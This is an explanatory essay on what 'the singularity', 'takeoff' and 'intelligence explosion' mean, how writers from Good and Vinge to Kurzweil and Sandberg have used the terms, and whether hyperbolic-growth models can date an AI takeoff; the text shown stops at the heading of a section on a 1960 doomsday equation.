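# What "the singularity" means, and whether the timing of an AI takeoff can be known

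## Altman's six words and the terms needed to read them

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "the singularity" loosely means a future time when technology improves so fast that the world becomes radically different. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, defines it in roughly those terms and adds that people have used the word inconsistently. Some use it to mean the pace of change, some a machine that improves itself, and some the difficulty of foreseeing what a far more intelligent machine would do. Whether anyone could know when the singularity happens is a separate question.

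Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, touched on that puzzle in a post on the social network X, dated 4 January 2025 and reproduced in the newsletter The Current. He wrote that he had always wanted to write a six-word story, and gave it: "near the singularity; unclear which side". A few minutes later, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025), he offered two readings: the simulation hypothesis, the idea that humans live inside a computer simulation, and "the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in the takeoff actually happens".

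Altman claims much more in that explanation than in the story. "Near" is already a rough forecast, since calling an event near requires some idea of its date. "Unclear which side" describes what a person could tell from the evidence available in January 2025. "Impossibility" is a much stronger claim, because it means that better evidence would not settle the question either. Altman also assumes that the takeoff contains a critical moment.

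### What "knowing when" can mean

Knowing the timing of an event can mean forecasting its date, recognising that it is happening while living through it, or dating it afterwards as a historian would. Altman's phrase doesn't distinguish between these, although being unable to do one doesn't imply being unable to do the others.

Ordinary events show how much the answers can differ. Seismologists can't predict the day of a large earthquake, but everyone in the city can tell when the ground is shaking, and instruments record the start to the second. People often learn that a recession has begun only when the statistics come in months later, and economists then give it a starting month. A navigator can calculate when a ship will cross the equator, but a passenger on deck won't see any sign of it.

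Other changes, like the one from Latin to French, didn't happen on a particular day, so linguists can't name one. "The impossibility of knowing when" could therefore mean that a date exists but is hidden from us, or that there is no date to know. More data might help in the first case, but in the second people can only agree on a convention, such as dating French from the earliest surviving text they are willing to call French.

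Precision also matters, because a forecast that is right to within ten years may be good enough for choosing a career but useless for deciding whether to release a product in March. It also matters who is supposed to do the recognising. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI companies use their newest systems internally first, so much of the relevant evidence exists only inside those companies. Staff at a laboratory might therefore recognise a change that the public and the government could not yet see.

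### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of a skilled human. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) reports a common feeling that AGI requires roughly human performance on most of the capabilities that AI researchers test, though some of them disagree. Other definitions are stricter. Fox Business describes AGI as a machine's ability to do any task a human can, which, taken literally, includes physical work such as plumbing. Two people could therefore watch the same machines for years and disagree about whether AGI had arrived, because one required only cognitive work and the other required physical work too.

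Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A machine that proves theorems no mathematician can prove is not yet a superintelligence if it is mediocre at running a business. Chan and colleagues think AI systems could become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics or breaking and defending computer systems, long before they are superhuman in general.

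Takeoff is the most ambiguous of these terms because people use it for two different periods. It can mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or the period in which AI begins to speed up its own development sharply. These periods need not start together. AI research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, which is why Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate it before most other work. If they do, AI could be speeding up its own development while it still falls short of skilled humans in many other jobs. Two people could then agree about every fact but disagree about whether takeoff had begun, because one was using the word for self-acceleration and the other for the rise beyond human level.

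In both uses a takeoff is a stretch of time. Altman's "critical moment in the takeoff" would be a point within it, but he doesn't say what would make that point critical. It might be the day AI research stops needing humans or the last day humans could still stop the process, and those days could be years apart.

Writers also distinguish takeoffs by their shape. AISafety.info defines a hard takeoff as a quick, sudden transition to superintelligence and a soft takeoff as a gradual one. A gradual takeoff can still speed up. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), predicts a "slow takeoff" that becomes very fast in the end. He also considers an intelligence explosion very likely, so that term can't just mean a sudden jump.

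### The research loop

Most of this depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work that produces better AI, which then does that work better still. Suppose a company sets an AI system to test small changes to how the company trains and runs its models. The system finds a few changes that together halve the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability. The company can now run twice as many copies of its AI researcher on the same machines. Those copies find more changes, which let the company run even more copies.

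Chan and colleagues divide the loop into two steps in much the same way. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems. The loop runs faster through software than through chips, because a company can use improved software almost immediately, whereas a better chip design has to wait for manufacturing and construction that typically take years. Even the software loop has delays, since a large training run can take three months or more.

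The loop does not have to speed up. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further halving of cost may take more work than the last. If the work gets harder faster than the workforce grows, progress slows down even though the loop continues. Ord deliberately defines "recursive self-improvement" to include such cases, as well as those in which humans do almost all the work and AI only helps. By that definition, the process began years ago. One of his minor examples is the use of AI in 2022 to design a more efficient method for multiplying matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly.

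An intelligence explosion, a term the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965, is recursive self-improvement in which each round comes faster than the last. Chan and colleagues define it by its result, a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of ordinary progress into months or less. They want governments to collect data that would help detect its onset, but they concede in an endnote to that proposal that defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure is "tricky", and leave it to future work.

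Specialists often don't distinguish between these terms in conversation. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. The interviewees used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" in relatively similar ways. This does little harm in discussions of whether AI will change the world, but it matters more in discussions of dates, because the loop could begin, accelerate and produce a superintelligence in three different years.

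### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a definition in which each AI builds its successor faster and better than the last time, "resulting in exponential growth". Strictly, "exponential" is the wrong word, because it means growing at a constant percentage rate, so that every doubling takes the same time. If the doublings keep getting shorter, the growth is faster than exponential.

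The standard example of such growth is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself rises with size. Ord illustrates it with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling every couple of years through human research. In the model, AI takes over this research. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half the time. The doublings then take two years, one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on. The total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are.

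Here is that series beside an exponential one. Both quantities start at size 1, and both need two years for their first doubling.

| Size | Year reached, exponential growth | Year reached, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 10 | 3.875 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |

The exponential quantity eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite in every year. The hyperbolic quantity passes 1,024 about a day and a half before year 4, and it passes every other finite size before year 4 too. Mathematicians call that date a singularity of the formula. A less confusing name is the critical time.

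If *A* is the size and *t* is the time in years, exponential growth follows the rule d*A*/d*t* = *kA*, where *k* is a fixed number, so the growth per unit of size never changes. The smooth curve through the hyperbolic column is *A* = 4/(4 − *t*), and its rule is d*A*/d*t* = *A*²/4. Its growth per unit of size is *A*/4, which is 25% a year at size 1, 50% at size 2 and 100% at size 4. At *t* = 4 the formula divides by zero.

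The two curves are hard to tell apart in the early years, and the hyperbolic one, which later explodes, may grow more slowly at first. After one year the exponential quantity is 1.41 and the hyperbolic quantity is 1.33. The hyperbolic formula ends at the critical time. Its growth rate rises smoothly from the first day until then, so no point marks the start of a takeoff.

No one seems to expect a real quantity to reach infinity. Ord says he isn't sure that anyone working in the field believes it. The usual view is that the formula may describe part of the growth well but must fail before the critical time, as physical limits take effect. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without having a critical time, for instance if each turn of the research loop takes at least some fixed minimum time.

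Chan and colleagues describe a less extreme series than Solomonoff's. They assume that AI does all of the research, that shortages of computing power and data don't slow it down, and that research effort pays off as well as some recent estimates from historical data suggest. The efficiency of AI software then doubles in 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the next four take 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the series continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 19 months. Chan and colleagues reject that as a real possibility because some problems have to be solved one after another and hardware speed is limited.

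The calculation gives a length of time, and its clock starts on the day when AI does all of the research. To turn 17 months into a date on the calendar, someone still has to say when that day is, and here opinion divides into roughly four views:

- The date can be calculated from existing trends, an approach whose best-known advocate, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, predicted in 2005, as Fortune (2026) recounts, that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045.
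- The decisive moment would pass without the people living through it recognising it, whatever they had forecast beforehand.
- There is no single moment to find, because the change is continuous and already under way, which is close to what Altman himself now maintains, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*.
- People could recognise a takeoff as it happened, provided that they had agreed in advance on a measurable threshold and were watching for it.

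## What different writers mean by the singularity

### What mathematics and black holes contribute

Mathematicians and physicists used the word "singularity" long before anyone applied it to AI. In mathematics it means a point where a function breaks down, typically because the function has no value there or grows without limit nearby. A simple example is 1/*x*, which equals 10 at *x* = 0.1 and 1,000 at *x* = 0.001, and has no value at *x* = 0. A hyperbolic growth curve has a singularity of this kind at its critical time.

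In physics, the best-known singularity is the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density. Most physicists take that infinity as a sign that the theory fails there. The event horizon lies some distance out from the centre. Not even light can escape from within it, so nobody outside can see what happens there. An astronaut falling into a very large black hole would feel nothing unusual on crossing the horizon, so the horizon fits Altman's "unclear which side" better than the centre does.

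Futurists took the idea of growth that runs away by a particular date from mathematics. They took two more ideas from black holes. At the centre, a trusted theory stops working, and the event horizon limits what someone can see from a given position. These three ideas are easy to mix up. In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, an essay against the whole vocabulary, Tyler complains that popular definitions switch between a horizon that nobody can see past and a place where things break down.

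The mathematical meaning has also led people to dismiss the idea too quickly. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, says many readers assume that a technological singularity must involve something becoming infinite, and then ignore it as physically impossible. He answers that Newton's theory of gravity contains infinities too. Its formula gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, but astronomers still use it for orbits. Similarly, the infinity in a hyperbolic growth formula is not a good reason to ignore the formula.

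### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The history usually starts with *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who had also worked on the theory of computing. Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

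Ulam puts the sentence before this one in quotation marks but not this one, so he is summarising a conversation, and nobody can tell which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own words, as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* does. The sentence before it is about von Neumann's fear that people might stop valuing abstract science. Ulam doesn't mention intelligent machines or give a date in the passage.

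"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in the mathematics of complex numbers. In any neighbourhood of such a point, however small, a function takes almost every possible value rather than simply growing large, so you can infer almost nothing about its value from being near the point. Both men would have known the term, though Ulam gives no hint that anyone intended the comparison.

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the argument about machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence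 explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good didn't call any of this a singularity. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the concept "later known as" the technological singularity. His conclusion also doesn't follow from his premises alone, since machines could keep designing better machines without the process speeding up.

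The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats Good's mechanism as the core meaning of the word. He places it between a loose sense, in which rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence both become infinite. He also says an intelligence explosion and a "speed explosion" could each happen without the other. Solomonoff's toy model describes a speed explosion, in which machines think faster but not better. If each generation in that model were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would also become infinite within the four years. Chalmers expects physical limits to prevent this, but he thinks speed and intelligence could both far exceed human levels before reaching those limits.

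### Vinge makes superhuman intelligence the point

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, linked the singularity to the creation of minds greater than ours. In a 1983 article for the magazine Omni, quoted in Transpolitica, he predicted that people would soon create such minds, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole". He was partly describing a problem for writers of technically careful science fiction, who were finding that they could no longer extrapolate to an interstellar future because greater-than-human intelligence would arrive first.

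The word spread more widely ten years later. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) called the singularity a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four ways to get there. The first, an intelligent computer, is the only one that is AI in the ordinary sense. The others are a large network that "wakes up", an interface that joins people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

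Vinge cites Ulam's report but thinks von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. For Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would just get more technical riches than they could absorb. If medicine, energy and transport advanced faster than ever over the next century while the best minds remained ordinary human ones, Ulam's sentence could describe the result, but it would not be a singularity by Vinge's definition.

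Vinge isn't consistent about this. Later in the same paper, he describes a future in which computer hardware stops improving and nothing ever wakes up, and there he calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity. A single superhuman machine that can't improve on itself would meet his first description but not his second. Vinge probably saw no conflict, since he expected a superhuman mind to speed up progress and to create still better minds more quickly. But that is a prediction about what such a mind would do, so it can't also be part of the definition.

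Vinge thought the future beyond the singularity was opaque, but he was willing to estimate when the singularity would arrive. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, a window he based largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and he added that its trigger would probably be unexpected. These positions are compatible because his "opaque wall" refers to the difficulty of predicting what happens after the singularity, not when it will occur.

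### Kurzweil's period

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* reached a much larger audience with a different definition. He defined the singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly (quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 145*, 2011). He based this on his "law of accelerating returns", under which each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so information technology improves exponentially and at a predictable rate.

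Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this is vaguer than earlier uses, which referred to the arrival of machine superintelligence. A period of rapid change has no obvious start date, and people living through a transformation can't yet know whether it is irreversible.

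Kurzweil nevertheless dated the singularity to 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning. He guessed how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society, and extrapolated the falling price of computation to estimate when that much would exist. On his trend, a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations a second by the early 2030s. His book also predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which it must be mistaken for a person in conversation.

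Kurzweil predicts that machines will match people in 2029, and they would presumably surpass us soon afterwards. Vinge would call that the singularity, but Kurzweil uses the term for the transformation of society that follows, which he expects in 2045.

Kurzweil also uses the black hole differently from Vinge, who used it to illustrate that we can't see what lies beyond the singularity. Kurzweil uses it to illustrate effects that begin long before the singularity arrives. The first chapter of his book, which The Kurzweil Library reproduces, compares the singularity to a black hole that alters matter and energy as they accelerate towards its event horizon, and says it is already transforming institutions in this way. Writers often miss this difference. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* describes Kurzweil's singularity as an "event horizon in AI" at which superintelligent machines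 emerge and replace humanity, although he expects people to merge with the machines.

Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*. In a review, Anna Sarosiek says that he opens by returning to the law of accelerating returns, and she objects that he overlooks many technological, biological, social and ethical constraints on progress.

### Three schools, and where they collide

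These ideas had become confused with one another, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, tried to separate them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He described three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil's Accelerating Change school argues that people expect the future to bring roughly as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but should expect more because technological change feeds on itself. In its strong form, the school holds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

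Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, starts from the fact that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. It holds that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. To predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue, and you would likewise need superhuman intelligence to predict what a superhuman intelligence will do.

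The Intelligence Explosion school, in which Yudkowsky places Good and himself, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, this loop is like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, the process quickly reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it. The process need not follow a smooth curve.

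Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might predict what the world will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, because the forecast depends on what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because progress after that point would be much faster than Moore's law predicts.

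Only one of Kurzweil's two dates has the same problem. His forecast of human-level AI in 2029 covers years in which humans still do the inventing, so even a strict believer in the event horizon can accept it. That believer would reject his 2045 forecast, which extends about fifteen years past the horizon. A strict believer in the intelligence explosion would also reject 2045, because the transformation should come sooner once machines do the research.

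The chess example isn't enough to establish the strong Event Horizon claim. A weak player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can predict with confidence that Deep Blue will win. People may therefore be able to predict outcomes even when they can't predict particular actions, and how many outcomes they can predict is a matter of degree.

Before Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed three meanings in 1998: extremely fast technological development, the creation of superhuman AI, and a point beyond which we can predict almost nothing. Bostrom's second meaning differs from Yudkowsky's third school, which describes a process that might produce superhuman AI. Such an AI could also arrive without that process.

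### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine meanings of the term from the literature. Only the first column of this table is his.

| Meaning, with some proponents | Moment, period or limit on knowledge? | What observation would show it had happened? | Could it happen without the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change: exponential or faster growth in technology, with matching economic and social change (Kurzweil) | Period | Decades of such growth across many technologies and in the economy | Yes. Human inventors could sustain it without any AI |
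| B. Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of more (Gary Flake) | Period | New tools measurably shorten the time needed to develop the next ones | Yes. If problems also get harder, overall progress need not accelerate |
| C. Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop (Good, Yudkowsky) | Period, perhaps a short one | AI systems build better successors, and each round comes faster than the last | Not without B, since it is a special case of it. It could stall before D |
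| D. Emergence of superintelligence (Singularity Institute) | Moment, if people agree on a test | One system beats the best humans at nearly all cognitive work | Yes. Steady human research could produce it |
| E. Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman minds make the future unforeseeable (Vinge) | Limit on knowledge | Good forecasters start to fail at ranges where they used to succeed | Yes. Unstable markets or politics could cause it |
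| F. Phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation (Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen) | Moment or period, depending on how sharp the shift is | A new kind of entity controls what people or institutions used to control | Yes. The evolution of multicellular life is a precedent without technology |
| G. Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings rewards and instability until a crisis comes (Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West) | Moment | Growth breaks down in a crisis and follows a different pattern afterwards | Yes, given earlier growth. No AI is necessary |
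| H. Inflexion point: growth stops speeding up and begins to slow (Theodore Modis) | Moment | The pace peaks, then falls for long enough to rule out a pause | Not without a preceding period of speeding up |
| I. Infinite progress: the rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time (few proponents, if any) | Moment | None, since no instrument can record an infinite rate | Not without faster-than-exponential growth beforehand |

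Sandberg groups the most common uses much as Bostrom and Yudkowsky did: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence.

Altman's phrase "which side" only makes sense for some of these rows. A superintelligence either exists or doesn't, so there is a before and an after. For accelerating change, the natural question is how far along we are. A prediction horizon depends on the person predicting. Someone with better information can see further ahead, so two people living in the same year can have different horizons.

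That D does not depend on C may be the most surprising entry in the table, since most popular accounts treat the two as one idea. Sandberg illustrates it with what he calls a linear takeover, in which machine ability rises by one point a year and never speeds up, while human ability stays fixed between 100 points for an ordinary adult and 105 for the best experts. A machine that starts at zero stays below the human range for a century, then crosses it in five years. Sandberg quotes Vinge's answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly". People are poor at telling apart levels of ability well below their own, so they would notice almost no progress for decades and then see what looked like a sudden leap.

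In the inflexion-point meaning, the singularity is the moment when progress is fastest and starts to slow. It may lie in the past. Sandberg describes a study of the history of physics by D. J. LePoire that fitted an S-shaped curve to progress in the subject and put its midpoint in 1925. Yudkowsky objected that this usage gives a definition without an argument, since nothing interesting seems to follow from having passed the point.

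Some meanings also allow more than one singularity. The economist Robin Hanson modeled two million years of world economic growth as three modes (hunting, farming and industry), in which output doubled every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively. Each change of mode counts as a phase transition, so in that sense humanity has already been through singularities, and Hanson thinks another could follow.

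Evidence for a singularity in one sense of the word may be useless for another. Researchers have tried to detect an approaching singularity in long records of population, output and inventions, sometimes by fitting hyperbolic curves to them. Sandberg thinks such data can bear on accelerating change but probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. An intelligence explosion depends on how well machines improve machines, and machines that could do this didn't exist for most of the years those records cover.

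### A test case: research doubles in speed

Suppose that AI tools let a company's researchers work twice as fast, so that halving the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability takes them four months instead of eight. The pace then stays at that rate, and no system is better than the best humans at research or at cognitive work in general. Has the singularity happened?

If the singularity means self-improving technology, it has happened in this case, because better technology sped up the development of technology. If the company had achieved the same doubling by hiring thousands of people, the singularity would not have happened in this sense, even though the graph of the company's progress might look identical.

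If the singularity means accelerating change, the answer is mixed. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, confined to one system or a small group, from a global one that covers the whole economy. Progress has sped up inside the company, but that alone doesn't transform human life as Kurzweil's definition requires.

There has been no intelligence explosion so far, because progress sped up once and then held steady, with no second round faster than the first. If the next halvings took two months and then one, that would begin to look like an explosion, even if every system were still below the best humans. Many copies of an average researcher might together get more done than a few brilliant people. Good's argument would not cover this case, because it starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone.

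The scenario assumes there is no superintelligence, but whether that is true depends on whether extra speed counts as extra intelligence. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a human brain. He doubted that speed alone would amount to much, and asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight. Chalmers likewise doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. Someone who does could say that a very fast human-level researcher already exceeds the best humans, and so is superintelligent.

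It is harder to say whether we have reached the prediction horizon. On the strong version we have not, because there is no superhuman mind whose actions we would need to predict. But on Sandberg's wording, rapid change alone can make the future unforeseeable. A firm that used to forecast its demand for computer chips five years ahead might now find that its forecasts fail after two. Its horizon would have moved closer, but the firm would not have reached it on any particular day.

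The company hasn't changed who is in charge, suffered a crisis or made infinite progress, so there has been no singularity in the sense of a phase transition, a complexity disaster or infinite progress. Nobody can tell yet whether this is the inflexion point. If technology never advances faster than the doubled pace, the singularity in that sense is happening now, and people will find out only after the pace has declined for a long time.

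Research could continue at the same steady pace, with humans leading all of it, until one year the newest system beats the best humans at nearly everything. The singularity would then have arrived by Vinge's first definition, but someone watching only the speed of research would have seen no change.

### Whether to drop the word

Sandberg notes that some critics, including Tyler, want to abandon the term. Tyler's mathematical objection is that exponential progress contains no singular point, because any stretch of an exponential curve looks like any other. Tyler would allow the name only for a curve that reached infinity. A participant in Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity?* similarly says that people who aren't talking about infinity should stop using a word that means "a divide by zero".

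Tyler is right that no point on an exponential curve is mathematically special, but something outside the curve can make one special. A flood that rises exponentially still reaches the top of the levee on a particular day. For AI, the comparable threshold might be the ability of the best humans. Tyler expects machines to overtake us gradually, because human intelligence covers a wide range and machines are far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others. This is a serious objection to a sharp date, but a weaker one to the whole idea, because a gradual overtaking could still take only a few years.

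He also rejects the prediction horizon, because he doubts that prediction fails everywhere at one point in the future. Small uncertainties grow in any chaotic system, but at different rates in different systems, so some things are unpredictable after seconds and others stay predictable for billions of years. In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler adds that the term has several contradictory meanings.

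Even careful writers switch between those meanings. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, by a computer scientist and self-described sceptic, introduces the singularity as a time when machine intelligence explodes (row C of the table). A few sentences later it is a moment when change becomes too fast to understand (row A), and then a "cultural event horizon" (row E). Ugar (2025), in *On the “bullshit” of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, treats the singularity, the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as one subject and calls the discussion hype that distracts ethicists from present harms. His point about priorities might hold whatever the words mean. But to show that the forecasts are hype, he would need a separate argument for each, because a good reason to doubt runaway self-improvement is not a reason to doubt a linear takeover.

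Researchers on AI alignment have tended to prefer Good's term, "intelligence explosion", which Tyler also recommends. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had "singularity" in its name, but one of its papers says that the institute doesn't know exactly when "the intelligence explosion" will occur. Yudkowsky used Good's term throughout a later report on how machines' intelligence might grow as they use it to improve themselves. LessWrong's entry on the singularity says that the site mostly concentrates on the intelligence-explosion meaning, and Chan and colleagues put "intelligence explosion" in the title of their 2026 paper. These examples show what some prominent groups prefer, but nobody has counted how often the field as a whole uses each term.

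Chalmers defends keeping the word "singularity". He thinks that if machines push speed and intelligence to their physical limits, the result would be close enough to a mathematical singularity that the name is "not altogether inappropriate". He can use the word without confusion because he says exactly which meaning he intends and sticks to it.

Transpolitica also keeps it, defining the singularity as an unprecedented break in human history that begins when AIs become comprehensively more intelligent than humans, lasts at most about a decade, and has practically unforeseeable outcomes. This definition is clearer than most, but also strict. If superintelligent machines transformed the world over fifteen years, or in ways someone had correctly predicted, that would not count as the singularity. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) defines it more loosely as "an event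 or phase" that radically changes civilisation, which leaves open even whether it has a date.

An older sense of "singularity" suits the unpredictability better than infinity does. Transpolitica finds it in an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of "singular points" at which an influence too small to notice can have enormous results. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and the spark that starts a forest fire. At such a point, an observer may know that something large is about to happen but not which way it will go.

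"Intelligence explosion" is more precise than "singularity", but it can't replace that term everywhere. Kurzweil uses "singularity" for a transformation of human life, which he forecasts for 2045. Substituting "intelligence explosion" would make this a forecast about machines improving machines, which could be wrong even if human life were transformed on schedule.

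## The view that the date can be calculated from trends

The best argument for calculating a date is that some trends have continued through events that might have been expected to end them. Kurzweil's favourite chart shows how much computation a thousand dollars would buy in each year since about 1900. The curve rises through the Depression and two world wars, as the machines change from electromechanical tabulators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Output per person in the United States has also grown at close to 2% a year since about 1870, through the same wars and slumps.

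Someone in 1900 who extended the curve would have been roughly right about how cheap computation would become, even though no engineer at the time could have described an integrated circuit. In Sandberg's summary, Kurzweil's explanation is that each method of computing improves exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and then a new method takes over. People also invest more in computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate rises. If this explanation is right, a forecaster doesn't need to know what the next invention will be.

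### How Kurzweil gets from a trend to a date

Calculating a date from a trend requires a threshold, and Kurzweil bases his on the human brain. He estimates that 10¹⁶ calculations per second are enough to reproduce what one brain does, so ten billion brains would require 10²⁶. He expects a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. At that price, matching the capacity of all human brains together would cost a trillion dollars, roughly what he expects the world to spend on computation each year.

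Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045. On the same trend, he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, and a year's spending on computing to buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He judges that this would be enough to transform human life. His 2029 date for human-level AI has a weaker basis, because it depends on more than the price of hardware. He expects hardware equal to one brain to become cheap in the 2020s, and allows some years more for researchers to work out the brain's methods and copy them in software.

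The billionfold threshold is a judgment, since no curve shows how large a surplus it takes to transform society. But if the computation that a dollar buys doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times higher delays the date by only ten years. An error in the growth rate can shift the date more, because thirty doublings take 30 years at one a year and 45 years at one every eighteen months. The larger worry is that the hardware could reach the threshold on schedule while nobody knows how to program it.

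### The critical time of a hyperbolic curve

A hyperbolic curve gives a date without any threshold, because it goes to infinity at a specific time, its critical time. Suppose a quantity *x* grows by the rule *x*′ = *k*·*x*^(1+*e*), where *x*′ is its growth per year and *k* is a constant. Dividing by *x* gives the growth rate, *g* = *k*·*x*^*e*. Growth is exponential if *e* is zero and hyperbolic if *e* is positive. With *e* = 0.1, each doubling of *x* raises the growth rate by about 7%.

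The derivative of *g* is *e*·*g*², so 1/*g* falls at a constant rate of *e* a year. It therefore reaches zero after 1/(*e*·*g*) years, where *g* is the starting growth rate, and at that point the growth rate is infinite. For the earlier curve *A* = 4/(4 − *t*), where *e* = 1 and *g* starts at 0.25, this gives the same four years.

The results below are for a present growth rate of 0.5 a year, which is about 65% growth over a year if the rate stays constant.

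| *e* | Years until the formula reaches infinity | Growth rate after 1 year | Growth rate after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 0.513 | 0.571 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.526 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

With one year of data, a forecaster has to distinguish 0.526 from 0.500 to tell whether the critical time is 20 years away or doesn't exist. With an error of only 0.013, the forecaster could mistake 20 years for 40. Five years of data make the cases much easier to distinguish, but only if *e* has stayed the same throughout.

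It also has to stay the same across an enormous range of sizes. With *e* = 0.1, the growth rate has only doubled by year 10, the halfway point, but *x* is about a thousand times its starting size. The forecaster assumes that today's rule will still hold after a thousandfold increase, and after much larger ones.

Sometimes the formula relies on an approximation that fails before the critical time. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) starts from a model in which the growth rate of a population *y* rises as e^(*Ky*), where *K* measures the feedback. Replacing e^(*Ky*) with 1 + *Ky* gives a simpler formula for the critical time, τ·ln(1 + 1/(*Ky*₀)), where *y*₀ is the present population and τ is a time constant. The replacement is accurate only while *Ky* is much smaller than 1, but *Ky* increases without limit as *y* grows toward infinity. If *Ky* is 0.1 today, the approximate formula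 puts the critical time 2.40τ away, while the original model puts it 1.82τ away.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

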